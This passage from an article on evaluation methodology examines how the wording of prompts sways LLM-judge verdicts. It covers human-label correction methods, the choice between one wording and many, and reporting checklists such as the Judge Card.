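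A researcher determined to find an effect could nearly always do so by trying different models and prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no effect, at least one combination of model and prompt gave a false positive, and for 68.3% of the real effects, at least one combination reversed the effect. High figures are to be expected when the researcher has about 90 combinations to try. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, at least one false positive would occur 99% of the time. The 31% is more worrying because it applies to people who choose one reasonable combination in good faith.

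The study doesn't show how much of this comes from wording. Only about a third of the prompts were paraphrases the researchers had generated, and most of the headline figures combine the choice of prompt with the choice of model. In a regression, the style of prompt (with or without examples, brief or detailed) accounted for less than 1% of the explained variance. But individual wordings can still change particular conclusions even if a style has no average effect, and the whole regression explained only 15% of the variation. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

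Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results from all of them. A developer testing whether new training has reduced sycophancy could do the same, fixing the set of wordings before running the judge on any replies from the new model.

### Correcting scores with human labels

Human labels can also correct the judge's results. In the simplest method, people label a random sample of the items, and the developer uses the gap between their labels and the judge's to adjust the judge's overall rate. Suppose two wordings give different rates of harm for the same 10,000 messages:

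| | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate on all 10,000 messages | 30% | 40% |
| Judge's rate on a random 200 | 32% | 42% |
| Human rate on the same 200 | 25% | 25% |
| Estimated excess | 7 points | 17 points |
| Corrected rate | 23% | 23% |

Wording B flags 10 points more than wording A both in the sample and overall, so the correction removes the difference. In practice, the corrected rates would rarely match exactly, because the sample is small. The method still corrects every wording to the same standard. Averaging over wordings can't do this if all of them are too strict.

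Baumann and colleagues tested two more elaborate versions of this kind of correction. *Design-based supervised learning* applies it to a regression. *Confidence-driven inference* has people label more of the items on which the model is likely to be wrong, and adjusts for the uneven sampling. When they simply mixed human and model labels, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses with no effect looked significant. Confidence-driven inference brought this down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it substantially. Both corrections missed many more real effects, raising the share missed by as much as 60 percentage points, because their estimates were less certain.

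Discarding the model's labels and using 1,000 human ones gave the best results on average, with wrong conclusions about 20% of the time. This comparison favours human labels because the sample came from the same labels that defined the right answer, so it contained no labelling errors. With very few human labels, adding labels from a strong model could still help.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) points out that this kind of correction can't remove systematic errors in the human labels. If annotators misread "harmful" as "offensive", the corrected rate will measure offensiveness.

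A developer who stops collecting labels when the result looks good can also bias the result. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that uses the judge's verdicts to decide which items people should label, and keeps the margin of error valid no matter when labelling stops.

### The case for a single wording

Averaging makes sense only if all the wordings measure the same construct. Kishore treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument. If three of five prompts cover accuracy and two cover clarity, the average weights accuracy at 60% and clarity at 40%, even though nobody chose those weights, and adding a sixth prompt would change them.

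One faulty prompt can also greatly increase the share of variance attributed to prompts. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Messing found that accuracy varied only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

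Camuffo and colleagues suggest standardising the scores from each prompt before averaging them, so that each prompt's scores have the same average and spread. This removes differences in strictness, but it also removes the overall level of the scores, so the result can be used to rank replies but not to calculate a pass rate. Standardising also doesn't help when the prompts measure different things.

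Survey organisations usually pretest a question and then keep its wording fixed so that they can compare answers over time. A developer can do the same by testing several wordings on a sample with human labels, choosing the one that agrees best with those labels, and fixing it before comparing models. The developer's effort goes into defining borderline cases, where most of the disagreement between wordings arises. When a written policy decides which messages a system blocks, averaging results over other versions of the policy would not measure the system in use.

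The drawback is that the result applies only to that wording. Kishore makes a similar point about judges. In the simulated example, treating the three judges as the whole instrument, instead of a sample of possible judges, raises reliability from 0.93 to 0.98. The higher figure is valid only for claims about those three judges.

Whether to use one wording or several therefore depends on the claim. A developer who says "our filter blocks 4% of messages" needs only the filter's own prompt. But "the new model is less deceptive than the old one" is a claim about deception, which should hold under any fair wording of the question, so the evidence should come from several wordings. Weng and colleagues leave open whether averaging over equivalent policies would make safety judges more stable without making them less accurate.

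### What to report

Whether the developer uses one wording or ten, readers need enough detail to repeat the measurement and judge how far it depends on the prompt:

| What to report | What to include |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text, with the rubric, any examples and the place where the item goes |
| Scale | Its range and labels, whether decimals are allowed, and the pass mark |
| Orders | The order of answers, scores and criteria, and whether it varied |
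| Model version | The exact version, date, settings and surrounding software |
| Repeat baseline | Agreement between identical runs, and the number of runs |
| Spread across wordings | The result for every wording tried, including those not used in the final score |
| Human check | Error rates in both directions, the number of items, and the question people answered |

The repeat baseline can fail without anyone noticing. In Anand's study, the software that passed requests to the judges initially returned a stored copy of the first answer for 99.8% of the repeats, which made the judges look perfectly consistent. Anand detected this because each response carried an identifier.

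For the human check, a single accuracy figure can hide the fact that a judge errs mostly in one direction. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against checklists of facts. It was wrong on only 4.7% of its verdicts, but it credited answers with 10.4% of the facts they lacked and missed 0.1% of those they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines produced 25 of the 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five.

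A report should also state what its margin of error covers. An interval based only on repeated runs leaves out the variation that comes from the choice of items and wording. In Anand's audit of 628 papers, about one in five or fewer even reported whether the researchers had run the evaluation more than once.

The Judge Card, a reporting template that Weng and colleagues propose for safety judges, includes some of the same information. It gives the model version, the date of the audit, the number of repeat runs and the rules for reading the judge's output. It also reports how many more verdicts flip under equivalent policies than across repeat runs, although the published examples don't show the repeat-run baseline. The examples also leave out the failure rate under each wording, so they don't show the net change. Accuracy is meant to appear alongside the card.

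Developers should also report whether verdicts move towards "safe" under a more lenient policy, a result that the card includes but the list above does not.
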